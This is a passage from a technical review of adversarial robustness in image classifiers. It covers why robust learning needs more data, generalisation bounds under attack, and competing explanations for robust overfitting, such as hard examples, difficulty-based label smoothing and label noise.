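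With few examples, every coordinate of the estimate is within the allowed radius ε, so the attacker can subtract the estimate from every positive input and add it to every negative one. Both clouds are then centred on the origin, and no classifier can separate them. The bound contains a logarithm because the radius must cover the largest of the d coordinates, which is somewhat bigger than a typical one.

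The attack uses one fixed change per class and does not depend on the classifier. Schmidt and colleagues link this to the observation that adversarial images made for one network often fool another. In their model, two learners with the same limited data share a weakness even if they use unrelated methods.

*Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves the same growth in a different setting. It studies simplified transformers, the type of network behind language models, that learn a task from labelled demonstrations in their input. One demonstration brings the natural error within any fixed distance of the best possible, while the adversarial error needs on the order of √d demonstrations. The difficulty comes from the attack radius, which is so large that the attacker can nearly cancel the class mean, and not from the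 noise, which does not grow with the dimension here.

Image researchers still cite the original result as motivation. *Robust Alignment* (2026), which proposes a training method, restates it as a factor of √d/log d in sample complexity. It also describes a gap in *error* that grows at this rate, which cannot be right because error never exceeds 1; the rate applies to the number of examples needed.

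### Binary inputs and thresholding

Schmidt and colleagues built a second model to imitate the nearly black-and-white images of MNIST. Every coordinate of the input is either +1 or −1, and matches the pattern for its class with probability 1/2 + τ. The two classes have exactly opposite patterns. When τ is of order d^(−1/4), one example is again enough for low natural error.

As before, linear classifiers need about √d examples, up to a logarithmic factor, when the radius is comparable to τ. At a radius above 3τ, every linear classifier has an adversarial error of at least one sixth, however much data it is trained on.

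A small non-linear step removes the need for extra data. If the classifier first replaces every non-negative value with +1 and every negative value with −1, no change smaller than 1 can affect the result. The adversarial error then equals the natural error, and one example is enough for both.

For instance, if 10,000 coordinates each agree with their class 60% of the time, a linear classifier learned from one example misclassifies about 0.002% of unaltered inputs. An attack of radius 0.04 cancels the classifier's average margin and raises the error to about 50%. With thresholding, even an attack of radius 0.99 does not affect the same classifier.

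Natural sample complexity is the same in the Gaussian and binary models, so it does not predict robust sample complexity. Robust sample complexity depends on the data distribution and on whether the classifier can represent a step that removes the attack. In the Gaussian model, no non-linear classifier can do better than the best linear one.

Schmidt and colleagues tested the idea on real images by replacing the first layer of an MNIST network with fixed thresholding filters. The network then needed far fewer training images to become robust. At a radius of 0.1, thresholding gave nearly the best robustness known at the time, without any change to the training algorithm. The same filters made no noticeable difference on CIFAR-10, as expected for photographs, whose pixels take many intermediate values.

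### The cost in the worst case over distributions

Schmidt and colleagues left open whether robustness also requires more data in the standard theory of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which counts the examples needed to learn with a fixed set of candidate classifiers under the worst possible distribution of data. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that robustness increases this number by at most a constant factor, even for the worst choice of allowed changes. The result holds even if every candidate classifier makes some mistakes.

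This does not contradict the Gaussian result. In the worst case, learning a linear classifier in d dimensions takes on the order of d examples even without an attacker, far more than √d. The two-Gaussian model is unusually easy for natural learning, but not to the same extent for robust learning. So the need for extra data depends on the distribution being much easier to learn naturally than the worst case. This may well be true of photographs, since networks classify them accurately with far less data than worst-case theory would require, but neither theorem proves it.

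The amount of data needed also depends on the learner. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) notes that minimising the worst-case loss can require arbitrarily more examples than ordinary learning, and for some sets of classifiers infinitely many. Chen and colleagues describe earlier work by Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro that helps reconcile this with the PAC result. For some sets of classifiers, every method that must choose from the set fails, but a method that may return a classifier from outside it succeeds. Adversarial training normally searches within one fixed network architecture, so a guarantee for the best conceivable learner may not apply to it.

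Requiring robustness against *every* allowed change also adds to the data needed. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* gives an example in which tolerating failure on a small share of the changes reduces the sample complexity to that of ordinary learning.

### When more data raises the natural accuracy cost

Adversarially trained models do worse on unaltered inputs, and Chen and colleagues show that this loss of accuracy may grow as the training set grows. If a shortage of data also explained this loss, more data should reduce it.

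They use Gaussian clouds again, setting every coordinate of the class mean to μ₀ and restricting weights to the range from −1 to 1. Their loss is linear, −y(w·x), so it rewards a large margin and does not count mistakes. The normally trained model gives every coordinate a weight of 1 or −1, matching the sign of its average in the training data. The robust model should do the same only if that average is larger than ε in absolute value, and otherwise give the coordinate zero weight. The published proof gives coordinates that don't meet this threshold the opposite sign, although zero weight has a lower worst-case loss. Correcting this halves the drop in natural accuracy at every sample size, but all the changes still go in the published direction.

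With a strong attacker (ε above μ₀), more data always widens the gap between the robust and normal models. More examples make it clearer that each coordinate is useful, which helps the normal model, but also that an attacker could cancel it, so the robust model drops it. With a weak attacker (ε below μ₀), the gap first widens and then shrinks towards zero. The normal model improves sooner, and the robust model catches up once its averages are precise enough to show that the coordinates exceed ε. For a single coordinate with μ₀ = 1 and σ = 2, the formula gives a peak at about 14 examples for ε = 0.5 and about 24 for ε = 0.9.

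The strong-attacker case has limited relevance to ordinary image benchmarks. When ε exceeds μ₀, the attacker can move the centres of both clouds to the same point, so no robust classifier exists. By contrast, the usual changes to photographs leave the object easy to recognise. The linear loss is another limitation, because a model that drops half of its useful coordinates loses half of its average margin but may make very few additional errors.

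### A trade-off that disappears with enough data

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization*, constructed a problem in which one predictor is best on both natural and adversarial inputs. Adversarial training still does worse than standard training on natural inputs when data are scarce. Poor optimisation cannot be the cause, because the training problem is convex and an optimiser cannot get stuck in an inferior local minimum.

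Nearly all the inputs are whole numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), and a few lie a small distance ε to either side of one. The correct output is the nearest whole number, plus some noise, so a graph of the correct function looks like a staircase. An attacker may move an input between a whole number and the two points at distance ε from it, which never changes the correct output.

With 40 examples, normal training fits something close to a straight line. The line is wrong for inputs just beside the whole numbers, but those are rare, and it extends well to steps missing from the training set. Adversarial training has to make the curve flat around each training point, which produces a more complicated curve that does badly on the missing steps. With 25,000 examples, every step appears in the training set, and the robust predictor has lower error than the normal one.

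If the correct output is instead the same for every input, the robust predictor is simple, and adversarial training helps at all sample sizes because it averages out noise. So a robust model needs more data only when robustness requires learning a more complicated function.

Raghunathan and colleagues then trained wide residual networks on parts of CIFAR-10, from one fortieth of the training images to all of them. The drop in natural accuracy shrank as the training set grew, so they extrapolate that it would disappear with enough data. They tested only radii from 1/255 to 4/255 and averaged most results over just two runs, so the extrapolation to the usual 8/255 is uncertain.

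They also mention that with one five-hundredth of the data, about 100 images, the adversarially trained network could be slightly more accurate on unaltered images than the normal one. The drop in accuracy from adversarial training therefore appears to start around zero, grow as data is added, and later shrink. This roughly matches the weak-attacker case of Chen and colleagues, although in their model the drop is never negative.

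On MNIST, adversarial training lowered natural error, especially when there were few training images. Earlier work had found that it raised natural error there, which Raghunathan and colleagues attribute to poorly chosen starting weights that kept adversarial training from converging. On CIFAR-10, they report that an adversarially trained network reached 100% training accuracy, both natural and robust, so failure to fit the training data does not explain its lower natural accuracy.

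### When adversarial training lowers robust accuracy

When data is scarce, adversarial training can even reduce robustness. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022) prove this in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy* for attacks that directly weaken the useful part of the input, such as a small mask over part of an object or motion blur on a flying bird.

In their model, the first coordinate is +r/2 for one class and −r/2 for the other, and all remaining coordinates are noise. The attacker may change only the first coordinate, by less than r/2, so the correct label never changes. There are fewer training examples than dimensions. The learner chooses the linear classifier with the largest margin, which is the one that gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to.

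Adversarial training has the same effect here as moving every training point towards the class boundary along the first coordinate, which weakens the only real signal in the training set. The noise coordinates do not move, and with so few points in so many dimensions, the learner can use them to separate the classes. As the training radius grows, the classifier puts less weight on the signal, so its error under attack on new inputs rises steadily.

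The effect can be large. With 1,000 dimensions, 50 examples, r = 12, unit noise and a radius of 4.5 in both training and testing, their formula gives an adversarial error of about 2% after normal training and about 31% after adversarial training.

Clarysse and colleagues found the same reversal on subsets of CIFAR-10 when the attacker could place a black 2 × 2 mask on the image. Adversarial training gave a higher robust error than normal training when there were few images, and a lower one when there were many.

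The result does not carry over to the usual ℓ∞ attacks. These change all the pixels slightly and exploit any of the network's weights, including those fitted to noise, so training against them penalises such weights. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Raghunathan and colleagues, adversarial training raised robust test accuracy from 3.5% to 45.8%.

### Subsampling real image datasets

The most direct test on photographs is to train on fewer of them and see whether natural or adversarial accuracy falls more. Schmidt and colleagues did this on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images. They drew nested subsets with equal proportions of each class. For each subset and test radius, they reported the best accuracy against 20-step PGD over several training radii and network sizes.

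On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took considerably more images than reaching the same natural accuracy. SVHN is the most informative case because it is large enough for accuracy to level off as images are added. More images kept improving robust accuracy well after natural accuracy had stopped improving.

These experiments support the claim that robustness needs more data, but they do not test the √d rule, because Schmidt and colleagues did not vary the dimension of the images or estimate a growth rate. Comparing sample sizes at equal accuracy can also exaggerate how much more data robustness needs. If the best achievable accuracy under attack is 80%, for example, a network will need many images to get near 80%, even if it approaches its maximum accuracy as quickly as a normal network does. The study also predates the work of Rice and colleagues on robust overfitting.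 If training continued past the most robust checkpoint, stopping earlier could have reduced the apparent need for data.

Schmidt and colleagues themselves give two reasons the Gaussian lower bound might not apply to photographs. Photographs may have much less noise than the theorem assumes. The bound also applies to algorithms that must work for nearly every possible θ, whereas a network can have useful assumptions built in. Convolutional layers, for instance, apply the same filters across the whole image, which leaves fewer weights to estimate.

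Schmidt and colleagues could conclude only that CIFAR-10 *may* be too small to train a standard convolutional network robustly. Subsampling cannot show what would happen with more than 50,000 training images. Testing that requires new photographs, unlabelled images or synthetic images.

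## What do theoretical bounds say about the gap?

The Gaussian model gives exact answers, but only for one artificial distribution. A generalisation bound covers any distribution, but it gives only an upper limit, which holds with high probability, on how much a model's test error exceeds its training error. Researchers have derived such limits for the adversarial gap from how flexible a set of classifiers is under attack, and from how much a single training example influences the trained model.

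### Rademacher complexity

Rademacher complexity measures how well a set of functions can match random noise. Toss a fair coin for each of the n training examples to get a sign s, either +1 or −1. Find the function in the set whose values on the examples agree best with these signs, and average that best agreement over all possible tosses:

$$\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{H}) = \frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sup_{h \in \mathcal{H}} \sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i\, h(x_i, y_i)\right]$$

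A set with only one function has complexity zero, because the signs cancel on average. If the functions are losses between 0 and 1, and the set can produce every pattern of 0s and 1s on the training examples, the complexity is 1/2.

To get the *adversarial* Rademacher complexity, Yin and colleagues replaced each loss with the worst loss that an allowed change can cause. For losses between 0 and 1, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every classifier f in the set at once:

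$$R_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) \le \hat{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}(f) + 2\,\mathfrak{R}(\tilde{\mathcal{H}}) + 3\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

The tilde marks the set of worst-case losses. The last term is about 0.02 for 50,000 images and δ = 1%, so the bound on the gap depends almost entirely on the complexity. When the complexity is 1/2, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the bound is uninformative. Large networks can fit random labels, so a useful bound needs a limit on the size of their weights.

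### The extra term for linear classifiers

Take all linear classifiers whose weight vector has an ℓp norm of at most W, such as the Euclidean length (p = 2) or the sum of the absolute weights (p = 1). An ℓ∞ attack lowers the margin by ε‖w‖₁, so the adversarial complexity of the scores is

$$\frac{1}{n}\,\mathbb{E}_{s}\left[\sup_{\|w\|_p \le W}\left(\sum_{i} s_i y_i\, w\cdot x_i \;-\; \varepsilon\|w\|_1 \sum_{i} s_i\right)\right]$$

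The largest value of this difference is at most the sum of the largest values of its two parts. The first part alone gives the natural complexity, because multiplying random signs by the labels leaves them random.

If the signs add up to a positive number, the second part is largest at w = 0, where it contributes nothing. If the sum is negative, the second part is largest when w has the largest possible ℓ1 norm. That norm is W·d^(1/q), where 1/p + 1/q = 1, and it is reached when all the weights have equal magnitude. The sum of n random signs has an average size of at most √n and is equally likely to be positive or negative, so the second part contributes at most εW·d^(1/q)/(2√n) on average.

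Yin and colleagues proved a slightly looser upper limit and a matching lower one:

$$\max\left\{\mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}),\; c\,\frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt{n}}\right\} \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}(\tilde{\mathcal{F}}) \;\le\; \mathfrak{R}(\mathcal{F}) + \frac{\varepsilon W d^{1/q}}{\sqrt{n}}$$

Here c is a constant between 0 and 1. *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (Awasthi, Frank and Mohri, 2020) improved the constant in the upper limit from 1 to 1/2 and showed that c can be 1/(2√2), about 0.35. The adversarial complexity is therefore never below the natural one, and the extra term is not an artefact of the proof.

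The factor d^(1/q) is independent of the dimension d only when p = 1, where 1/q = 0. The attacker exploits the ℓ1 norm of the weights, which an ℓ1 limit caps directly. Any other limit lets this norm grow with the number of weights. For CIFAR-10 inputs, with d = 3,072, the factor is 1 under an ℓ1 limit and √3,072 ≈ 55 under an ℓ2 limit.

The dependence on dimension varies with the attack. For an attacker limited in ℓr norm, Awasthi and colleagues replace the factor with the larger of 1 and d^(1−1/r−1/p). Against an ℓ2 attack, an ℓ2 limit on the weights is enough to remove the dependence.

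### How much the factor of 55 matters

The factor of 55 does not seem to explain why the adversarial gap is so much wider than the natural one, because the natural complexity under an ℓ2 limit grows with the length of the images, which also grows with √d. If the typical (root-mean-square) pixel value is half the pixel range, a CIFAR-10 image has a length of about 28, and the natural complexity is between 20W/√n and 28W/√n. At a radius of 8/255, the attack adds at most 0.87W/√n, which is less than 5% of the natural complexity.

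An ℓ1 limit also helps less than the factor suggests, because the same value of W is a different restriction under each norm. A classifier that relies equally on all 3,072 inputs has an ℓ1 norm 55 times its ℓ2 norm, so an ℓ1 limit must be 55 times as large as an ℓ2 limit to allow it. The advantage appears only if a few inputs are enough for good predictions.

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of dimension with linear classifiers trained on 1,000 MNIST images. They shrank the images from 784 pixels to 196 or enlarged them to 3,136, rescaling the pixel values to preserve each image's Euclidean length. The adversarial gap grew with dimension, as the theory predicts. However, the enlarged images contain four copies of each pixel at half its value. For a linear classifier, an attack of radius ε on these images is equivalent to an attack of radius 2ε on the originals. If each copy had kept its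 full value, the enlarged problem would have been identical to the original. The experiment therefore shows that the gap grows when the attack is larger relative to the pixel values, but not that dimension matters by itself.

### VC dimension and the missing cost

The result is different for linear classifiers under an older measure of flexibility, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, which is the largest number of points that a set of classifiers can label in every possible way. According to Yin and colleagues, Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal proved in 2018 that an attacker does not increase the VC dimension of linear classifiers, so guarantees based on it are the same with and without an attack.

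This is consistent with the Rademacher result. VC dimension usually depends on the number of parameters and, like the PAC guarantees, covers the worst possible distribution. Rademacher complexity depends on the actual training inputs and the size of the weights, so it can reveal a gap that is too small to show up in the VC dimension.

VC theory gives few bounds that anyone can calculate for neural networks. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (Xiao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) points out that two of the main results depend on quantities that nobody has worked out for networks. A third can be computed, but it assumes that the attacker chooses from k possible changes, and the bound grows with k. An ℓ∞ ball contains infinitely many changes. Even if an attacker could only move each value in a CIFAR-10 image up or down by the maximum amount, there would be 2^3,072 options.

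### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The worst attack has a simple formula for a linear classifier but not for a deep network, so early work on deep networks replaced the adversarial loss with a surrogate, which is larger but easier to analyse. Yin and colleagues did this for networks with one hidden layer.

A bound that uses a surrogate can limit the test error but not the gap. Suppose a network has 4% adversarial error on its training images while the surrogate gives 60%. The test error is then at most 60% plus a complexity term, so the gap could be zero or more than 50 points. Awasthi and colleagues derived bounds without surrogates for networks with one hidden layer, and Xiao and colleagues later did so for networks of any depth.

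The deep case is difficult because every network has its own worst-case images. The usual proof picks a finite collection of networks such that every allowed network gives similar outputs to one of them on the same inputs. Under attack, however, two networks with similar weights may face different inputs.

Xiao and colleagues solve this by comparing two networks on the same worst-case image. For a given original image, they use the worst-case image of the network with the higher worst-case loss. The other network's worst-case loss is at least its loss on this image, so the difference between the two worst-case losses is no larger than the difference between the networks' losses on this image. The usual proof can then continue.

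For a network with l layers and at most h units per layer, the resulting bound on the adversarial complexity is of order

$$\frac{(B + \varepsilon)\, h \sqrt{l \log l}\;\prod_{j=1}^{l} M_j}{\sqrt{n}}$$

B is the largest norm of a training input, and M_j is an upper limit on the Frobenius norm of layer j (the square root of the sum of its squared weights). For an ℓ∞ attack, the bound has an extra factor of √d, and B becomes the largest pixel value.

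### Comparing the deep bound with measured gaps

Xiao and colleagues report bounds above 10⁹ on CIFAR-10 for VGG networks, a family of convolutional image classifiers. An error rate cannot exceed 1, so these bounds are far too large to constrain it. They may still be useful if the quantities in them rise and fall with the gap.

Xiao and colleagues tested this on 88 networks. A VGG-19 had a natural generalisation gap of 10.45 points when trained normally and 26.34 points when trained adversarially. The adversarially trained VGG-19 had an adversarial gap of 58.90 points, so its excess gap was 32.56 points. The adversarially trained networks also had larger weight norms relative to their margins. This fits the increase in the natural gap, although the two training methods can differ in many other ways.

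Weight norms cannot explain the excess gap, because both gaps are for a network with the same weights. Xiao and colleagues attribute the difference to the other terms in the adversarial bound. With pixel values up to 1 and a radius of 8/255, replacing B with B + ε raises the bound by only 3%. The width factor h raises it much more, but h comes from the method of proof and is missing from their lower bound. The smaller margins on attacked images might account for part of the excess, but Xiao and colleagues use the same margin for both gaps.

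### Algorithmic stability

Rademacher bounds cover every classifier in a set, regardless of how training chooses one. Stability analysis takes the training algorithm into account by comparing the weights it produces before and after one training example is replaced. If the two sets of weights are nearly the same, the model cannot depend much on any single example, so it should do about as well on new examples as on those it trained on.

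Two runs of gradient descent can use training sets that differ in only one of n examples. If the loss is convex and smooth and the steps are small, only steps on that example can push the two sets of weights further apart. About one step in n uses that example, so the difference between the weights grows with the number of steps but shrinks with more data.

The first part of this argument fails under adversarial training. The two runs attack the shared image separately and may alter it differently, so their gradients can differ even when their weights are almost equal. For example, in a linear classifier with a single weight w, the attack lowers the margin by ε|w|, and the slope of this term jumps from −ε to +ε as w passes zero. Here, taking the maximum over perturbations makes the loss less smooth, by an amount that grows with the radius ε.

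Four of the researchers behind the deep Rademacher bound, together with Jue Wang, analysed this effect in 2022. Hosseini, Cao and Sayed (2025), in *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training*, extended the analysis to decentralised training, in which several machines train on their own data and average their weights with their neighbours'. With n examples in total, T steps and a step size of μ, they obtain

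$$\left|\,\mathbb{E}\left[R_{\mathrm{adv}} - \hat{R}_{\mathrm{adv}}\right]\right| \;\le\; 2 L_w\, \mu T \left(L_{wx}\,\varepsilon + \frac{L_w}{n}\right)$$

L_w limits how fast the loss changes with the weights, and L_wx limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes with the input. The bound grows with the attack radius and the length of training. More data shrinks only the second term in the brackets, so the term due to the attack remains however large the training set is.

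Hosseini and colleagues checked the trends with logistic regression on artificial data, using ten machines with ten examples each. The adversarial gap widened with both the radius and the number of steps. Logistic regression is a convex problem, as the theorem requires, but training a deep network is not. In *PRBench*, a benchmark of robustness to random perturbations, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) derive a similar bound without assuming convexity. Their bound also grows with the radius and the number of steps, but its extra term stays positive at a radius of zero, so it does not isolate the effect of the attack.

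### Does stability explain robust overfitting?

Experimental results broadly match the theoretical bounds. Rice and colleagues found that the adversarial gap kept widening late in training, and Wei and colleagues found that robust overfitting worsened as the perturbation radius grew to 8/255.

The bound's growth does not match the timing of robust overfitting. When the step size varies, the bound grows with the sum of the step sizes so far. In the 200-epoch schedule of Rice and colleagues, about 95% of that sum accumulates before the first drop in step size, while adversarial test error is still falling. Robust overfitting sets in after the drop, when the bound barely grows.

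The bound also doesn't match the observed effect of data. Its attack term is independent of n, but the late decline disappeared when Wang and colleagues added 20 million generated images. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the gap can be smaller than its upper bound, but it makes the attack term a poor guide to the behaviour of deep networks with plenty of data.

Hosseini and colleagues also combine their bound with a second one, on how far training is from the optimum, that falls as 1/(μT). The combined bound is smallest at an intermediate stopping point. When the attack term dominates, the best value of μT is proportional to 1/√ε, so quadrupling the radius ε would halve the recommended amount of training. This supports early stopping in principle, but a held-out set gives a far more reliable stopping point than the formula.

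### Expressive power

A network may also generalise poorly under attack because it is too small to represent a robust classifier. Li and colleagues put forward this expressive-power argument in 2022, and *Does Order Matter* cites it as a reason why robust generalisation is intrinsically hard.

A network can be large enough to be robust on its training set but too small to be robust on the whole distribution, as an invented example shows. The inputs lie at the 2^d corners of a d-dimensional cube whose sides are much longer than the attack radius, and each corner has a fixed, randomly chosen label. One extra coordinate also reveals the label, but its magnitude is smaller than the attack radius. A classifier can label natural inputs by reading that coordinate alone, but an attacker can erase it, so a robust classifier has to store the corners' labels. Storing n labels is enough for robustness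 on n training examples, but robustness on new examples requires storing nearly all 2^d, which for most labellings takes a number of parameters that grows exponentially with d.

If a network is too small to represent a robust classifier, more data cannot help, but a larger network might. Rice and colleagues found slightly lower adversarial test error in wider networks, which is consistent with this. But limited capacity cannot explain robust overfitting, because the same network was more robust earlier in training. Photographs are not labelled at random, and nobody knows how large a network must be to classify them robustly.

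### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke's law of robustness relates a network's size to how smoothly it can fit the training data. The Lipschitz constant L of a function is the most that its output can change per unit of change in the input, so a small L limits how much an attacker can change the output with a small perturbation. *Does Order Matter* describes the law as saying that, for a broad class of input distributions, fitting n noisy examples in d dimensions with a moderate L requires on the order of nd parameters. For CIFAR-10, where d is 3,072, nd is about 150 million, while the wide residual networks common in adversarial training have tens of millions of parameters. This comparison is only rough, because the law leaves out constant factors and photographs probably vary in far fewer than d independent ways.

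The law is about fitting the training set and does not directly limit test error. Bubeck and Sellke left the connection to robust generalisation as an open problem, which *Does Order Matter* takes up for squared loss and ℓ2 attacks. If σ² is the noise in the labels, no predictor can have a test loss below σ². On the training set, an attack can increase the error of a smooth function only by a limited amount. Subtracting one from the other gives

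$$R_{\mathrm{adv}} - \hat{R}_{\mathrm{adv}} \;\ge\; \sigma^2 - \left(\sqrt{\hat{R}_{\mathrm{nat}}} + L\varepsilon\right)^2$$

For example, with σ² = 0.25, a natural training loss of zero and Lε = 0.1, the adversarial gap is at least 0.24. But the natural gap is at least 0.25, because the function has fitted the noise. The inequality shows that overfitting noise produces an adversarial gap, but not that this gap is wider than the natural one.

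The same paper proves that, for the set of all functions with a given L, the attack at most doubles the complexity of the loss. This is because taking the highest or lowest value of such a function within a fixed radius of each input gives another function with the same L, which is also in the set. The resulting minimum L is of order n^(1/d), the same as in an earlier version of the law that doesn't cover attacks. For CIFAR-10, n^(1/d) is 1.004, so the bound rules out almost nothing. When the analysis covers only functions with a small loss, the minimum L does depend on the attack radius.

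### Which regularisers the theory recommends

For linear classifiers, the bounds support using an ℓ1 penalty against ℓ∞ attacks and, equally, ordinary weight decay against ℓ2 attacks. These are the best-founded recommendations because the upper and lower bounds on the complexity agree up to a constant. However, an ℓ1 penalty should help only if a classifier that uses few inputs can do well. Yin and colleagues found that it narrowed the adversarial gap on MNIST, but they plotted only the gap, so it is unclear whether test error fell.

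The case is weaker for deep networks. The bound of Xiao and colleagues is lower when the weights are small relative to the margin, which supports weight decay. They also prove a version that limits the sum of absolute weights entering each unit. This version removes the factor of √d under ℓ∞ attack, but in their trained VGG-16 and VGG-19 networks the product of these sums was even larger than the product of the Frobenius norms.

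Any bound of this kind is smallest when all the weights are zero and the network gives every image the same score. The theory can therefore help identify what to penalise, but not how strongly, and it does not guarantee that a penalty will lower adversarial test error.

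## What does the network learn late in training that fails on new data?

Researchers disagree about what an adversarially trained network learns during robust overfitting that makes it less robust on new images. They have blamed memorised images, labels that do not suit the perturbed images, the loss of useful features, and sudden confidence in particular images. Most tested their explanation by removing the supposed cause and checking whether robust overfitting disappeared. This test can mislead because anything that stops a network from fitting its training set closely may reduce overfitting, whatever its cause.

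### Hard images that the network can only memorise

Some training images are not typical of their class. A network can learn such an image through features it shares with other images, or by memorising details unique to it. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Regularizing Hard Examples Improves Adversarial Robustness* that under adversarial training, a network can learn these images only by memorising them. They rank the CIFAR-10 training images by how often the network misclassifies them during training, and call the highest-ranked images hard.

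An attack moves every image towards the class boundary, but this matters more for images already close to it. In an invented example with two classes, a logistic classifier gives an easy image a score of 6 and a hard one a score of 1, and an attack lowers both by 0.8. The probability of the wrong class stays below 1% for the easy image but rises from 27% to 45% for the hard one. Lee and colleagues proved a version of this effect for linear classifiers and found the same pattern in networks. As the training radius grew from zero to 8/255, the prediction error on the 10,000 hardest images rose steadily, while the error on the 10,000 easiest stayed small.

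The timing also fits. When the learning rate dropped at epoch 100, robust training accuracy on the hard images began to rise and robust test accuracy began to fall. Accuracy on the easy images did not change.

To check for memorisation, Lee and colleagues trained networks with and without the 5,000 hardest images. Robust accuracy on these images was as high as 100% when they were in the training set and 0% when they were not. The zero is partly a result of the selection, since networks tend to get these images wrong. Training on the 10,000 hardest images alone is a better test. Normal training on them gave 77.60% natural test accuracy, almost as much as the 78.46% from the 10,000 easiest. Adversarial training on them gave only 8.68% robust accuracy, which is worse than guessing, against 39.56% from the easiest. The hard images are therefore useful for natural accuracy, but a network trained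 on them alone does not become robust.

Removing the 10,000 hardest images from the full training set raised robust accuracy from 51.80% to 53.36%, although the network had a fifth less data. Natural accuracy fell from 87.19% to 84.70%. Removing the 10,000 easiest images lowered robust accuracy to 49.71%. Removing hard images helped less at smaller radii and in normal training. Lee and colleagues give only one figure per network here, not separate figures for the best and final checkpoints, so it is unclear how much of the late decline the hard images explain.

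They also gave the 5,000 hardest images random labels. Natural accuracy fell but robust accuracy hardly changed, so the correct labels had contributed little more to robustness than random ones did.

Their theoretical model is less convincing. It gives normal images a robust feature and hard images a memorised feature that withstands attacks on the training images but not on new ones. In the published formula, hard images affect accuracy on normal images only through a constant added to the classifier's score, and this constant should be zero when the two classes are symmetric. Their conclusion that hard images reduce robust accuracy on normal ones does hold if the attacker can also change the memorised feature, because the classifier gives that feature more weight as it trains on more hard images. With a robust feature of mean 2, unit noise and an attack radius of 1, robust accuracy on normal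 images then falls from 84% without hard images to 77% with one hard image for every four normal ones.

### Smoothing labels in proportion to difficulty

Removing hard images costs natural accuracy, and the best number to remove depends on the dataset and the radius. In place of removal, Lee and colleagues propose a regulariser based on label smoothing. An ordinary training label gives the correct class a probability of 1. Label smoothing lowers this to some value λ and divides the rest among the other classes, so the network no longer gains by becoming completely certain. Their method, difficulty proportional label smoothing (DPLS), uses a different value for each image:

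$$\lambda_i = 1 - (1-\lambda)\,s_i$$

Here s_i is the difficulty of image i, rescaled to run from 0 (easiest) to 1 (hardest). The method counts mistakes on the unaltered images for 90 epochs, then starts applying the smoothed labels ten epochs before the learning rate first drops.

The table shows the robust accuracy of a wide residual network on CIFAR-10 against A³, a strong automatic attack, at three radii. "Uniform smoothing" spreads the same total amount of smoothing evenly over all images.

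| Radius | PGD training alone (%) | Hardest 10% removed (%) | Uniform smoothing (%) | DPLS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 51.80 | 52.56 | 51.99 | 54.03 |
| 4/255 | 71.96 | 72.64 | 71.55 | 74.01 |
| 2/255 | 83.04 | 82.70 | 83.13 | 84.51 |

Uniform smoothing had almost no effect, so it matters which images receive smoothing. DPLS barely changed natural accuracy at 8/255 (87.13% with it, 87.19% without).

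If perturbation makes hard images harmful, the gain should be smaller at smaller radii. It does fall in absolute terms, from 2.2 percentage points at 8/255 to 1.5 at 2/255. But the adversarial error is also lower at small radii, and the gain as a share of that error rises from 5% to 9%. The evidence that hard images do more harm in adversarial than in normal training therefore comes mainly from the removal experiments.

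DPLS raised robust accuracy by about 2 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 1.6 on STL-10, another small set of photographs. On SVHN, it raised accuracy under PGD from 52.88% to 76.53%, but under the stronger A³ attack only from 35.20% to 42.01%. Much of the apparent gain therefore came from PGD missing adversarial examples that A³ found.

If this explanation is right, a good regulariser should limit how closely the network fits hard images late in training, without affecting how it fits the others.

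### Labels that no longer suit the perturbed image

Adversarial training changes an image to look more like another class to the network, but keeps the original label. *Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Liu and Shang, 2021) argues that this amounts to training on wrong labels. Suppose many identical images certainly show a cat, but after perturbation the right label would be 90% cat and 10% something else. Labelling them all as cats then has the same effect as getting 10% of the labels wrong. The paper proves that, under certain smoothness conditions, this label noise grows with the perturbation radius and is smaller when the images are clear examples of their class.

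Fitting wrong labels can make a network more vulnerable to adversarial attack. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) describes networks trained on data with some random labels. As the share of random labels increased, adversarial error rose sharply, while natural test error rose much more slowly. This is probably because a network fits a mislabelled image by giving the wrong answer in a small region around it. Few new images fall inside such a region, but an attacker can alter many of them so that they do.

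Dong and colleagues tested whether perturbed images with their original labels are enough to cause overfitting. They attacked 5,000 CIFAR-10 images once, then trained a network on the perturbed images without further attacks. At a perturbation radius of 16/255, the network overfitted strongly. It did not overfit on the original images, or on images with Gaussian noise of a much larger radius. So robust overfitting does not require an attack that adapts to the network at every step. The comparison does not prove that the labels cause the overfitting, because attacks also differ from Gaussian noise in pushing images towards particular classes.

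They then replaced each label with a mixture of the original label and the class probabilities that an adversarially trained network predicted for the perturbed image. They tuned the mixture on held-out perturbed images and trained a second network on the new labels. In an 18-layer residual network, the drop in AutoAttack accuracy between the best and final checkpoints shrank from 5.93 to 0.25 points on CIFAR-10 and from 5.04 to 0.12 on CIFAR-100. With a fixed mixture taken from earlier work, the drop on CIFAR-10 was still 2.43 points.

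This removed robust overfitting more completely than any of the other experiments did. But softer labels also discourage the network from memorising images, so they might help even if the original labels were right.

Dong and colleagues expected label noise to also produce double descent over training time, as others had seen in normal training with many wrong labels. When Dong's team trained a fairly large network for far longer than usual at a constant learning rate, adversarial test error rose and then fell again after about 1,000 epochs. The error only rose in a medium-sized network and never rose in a small one. Rice and colleagues had regarded robust overfitting and double descent as separate effects, but had trained for a much shorter time.

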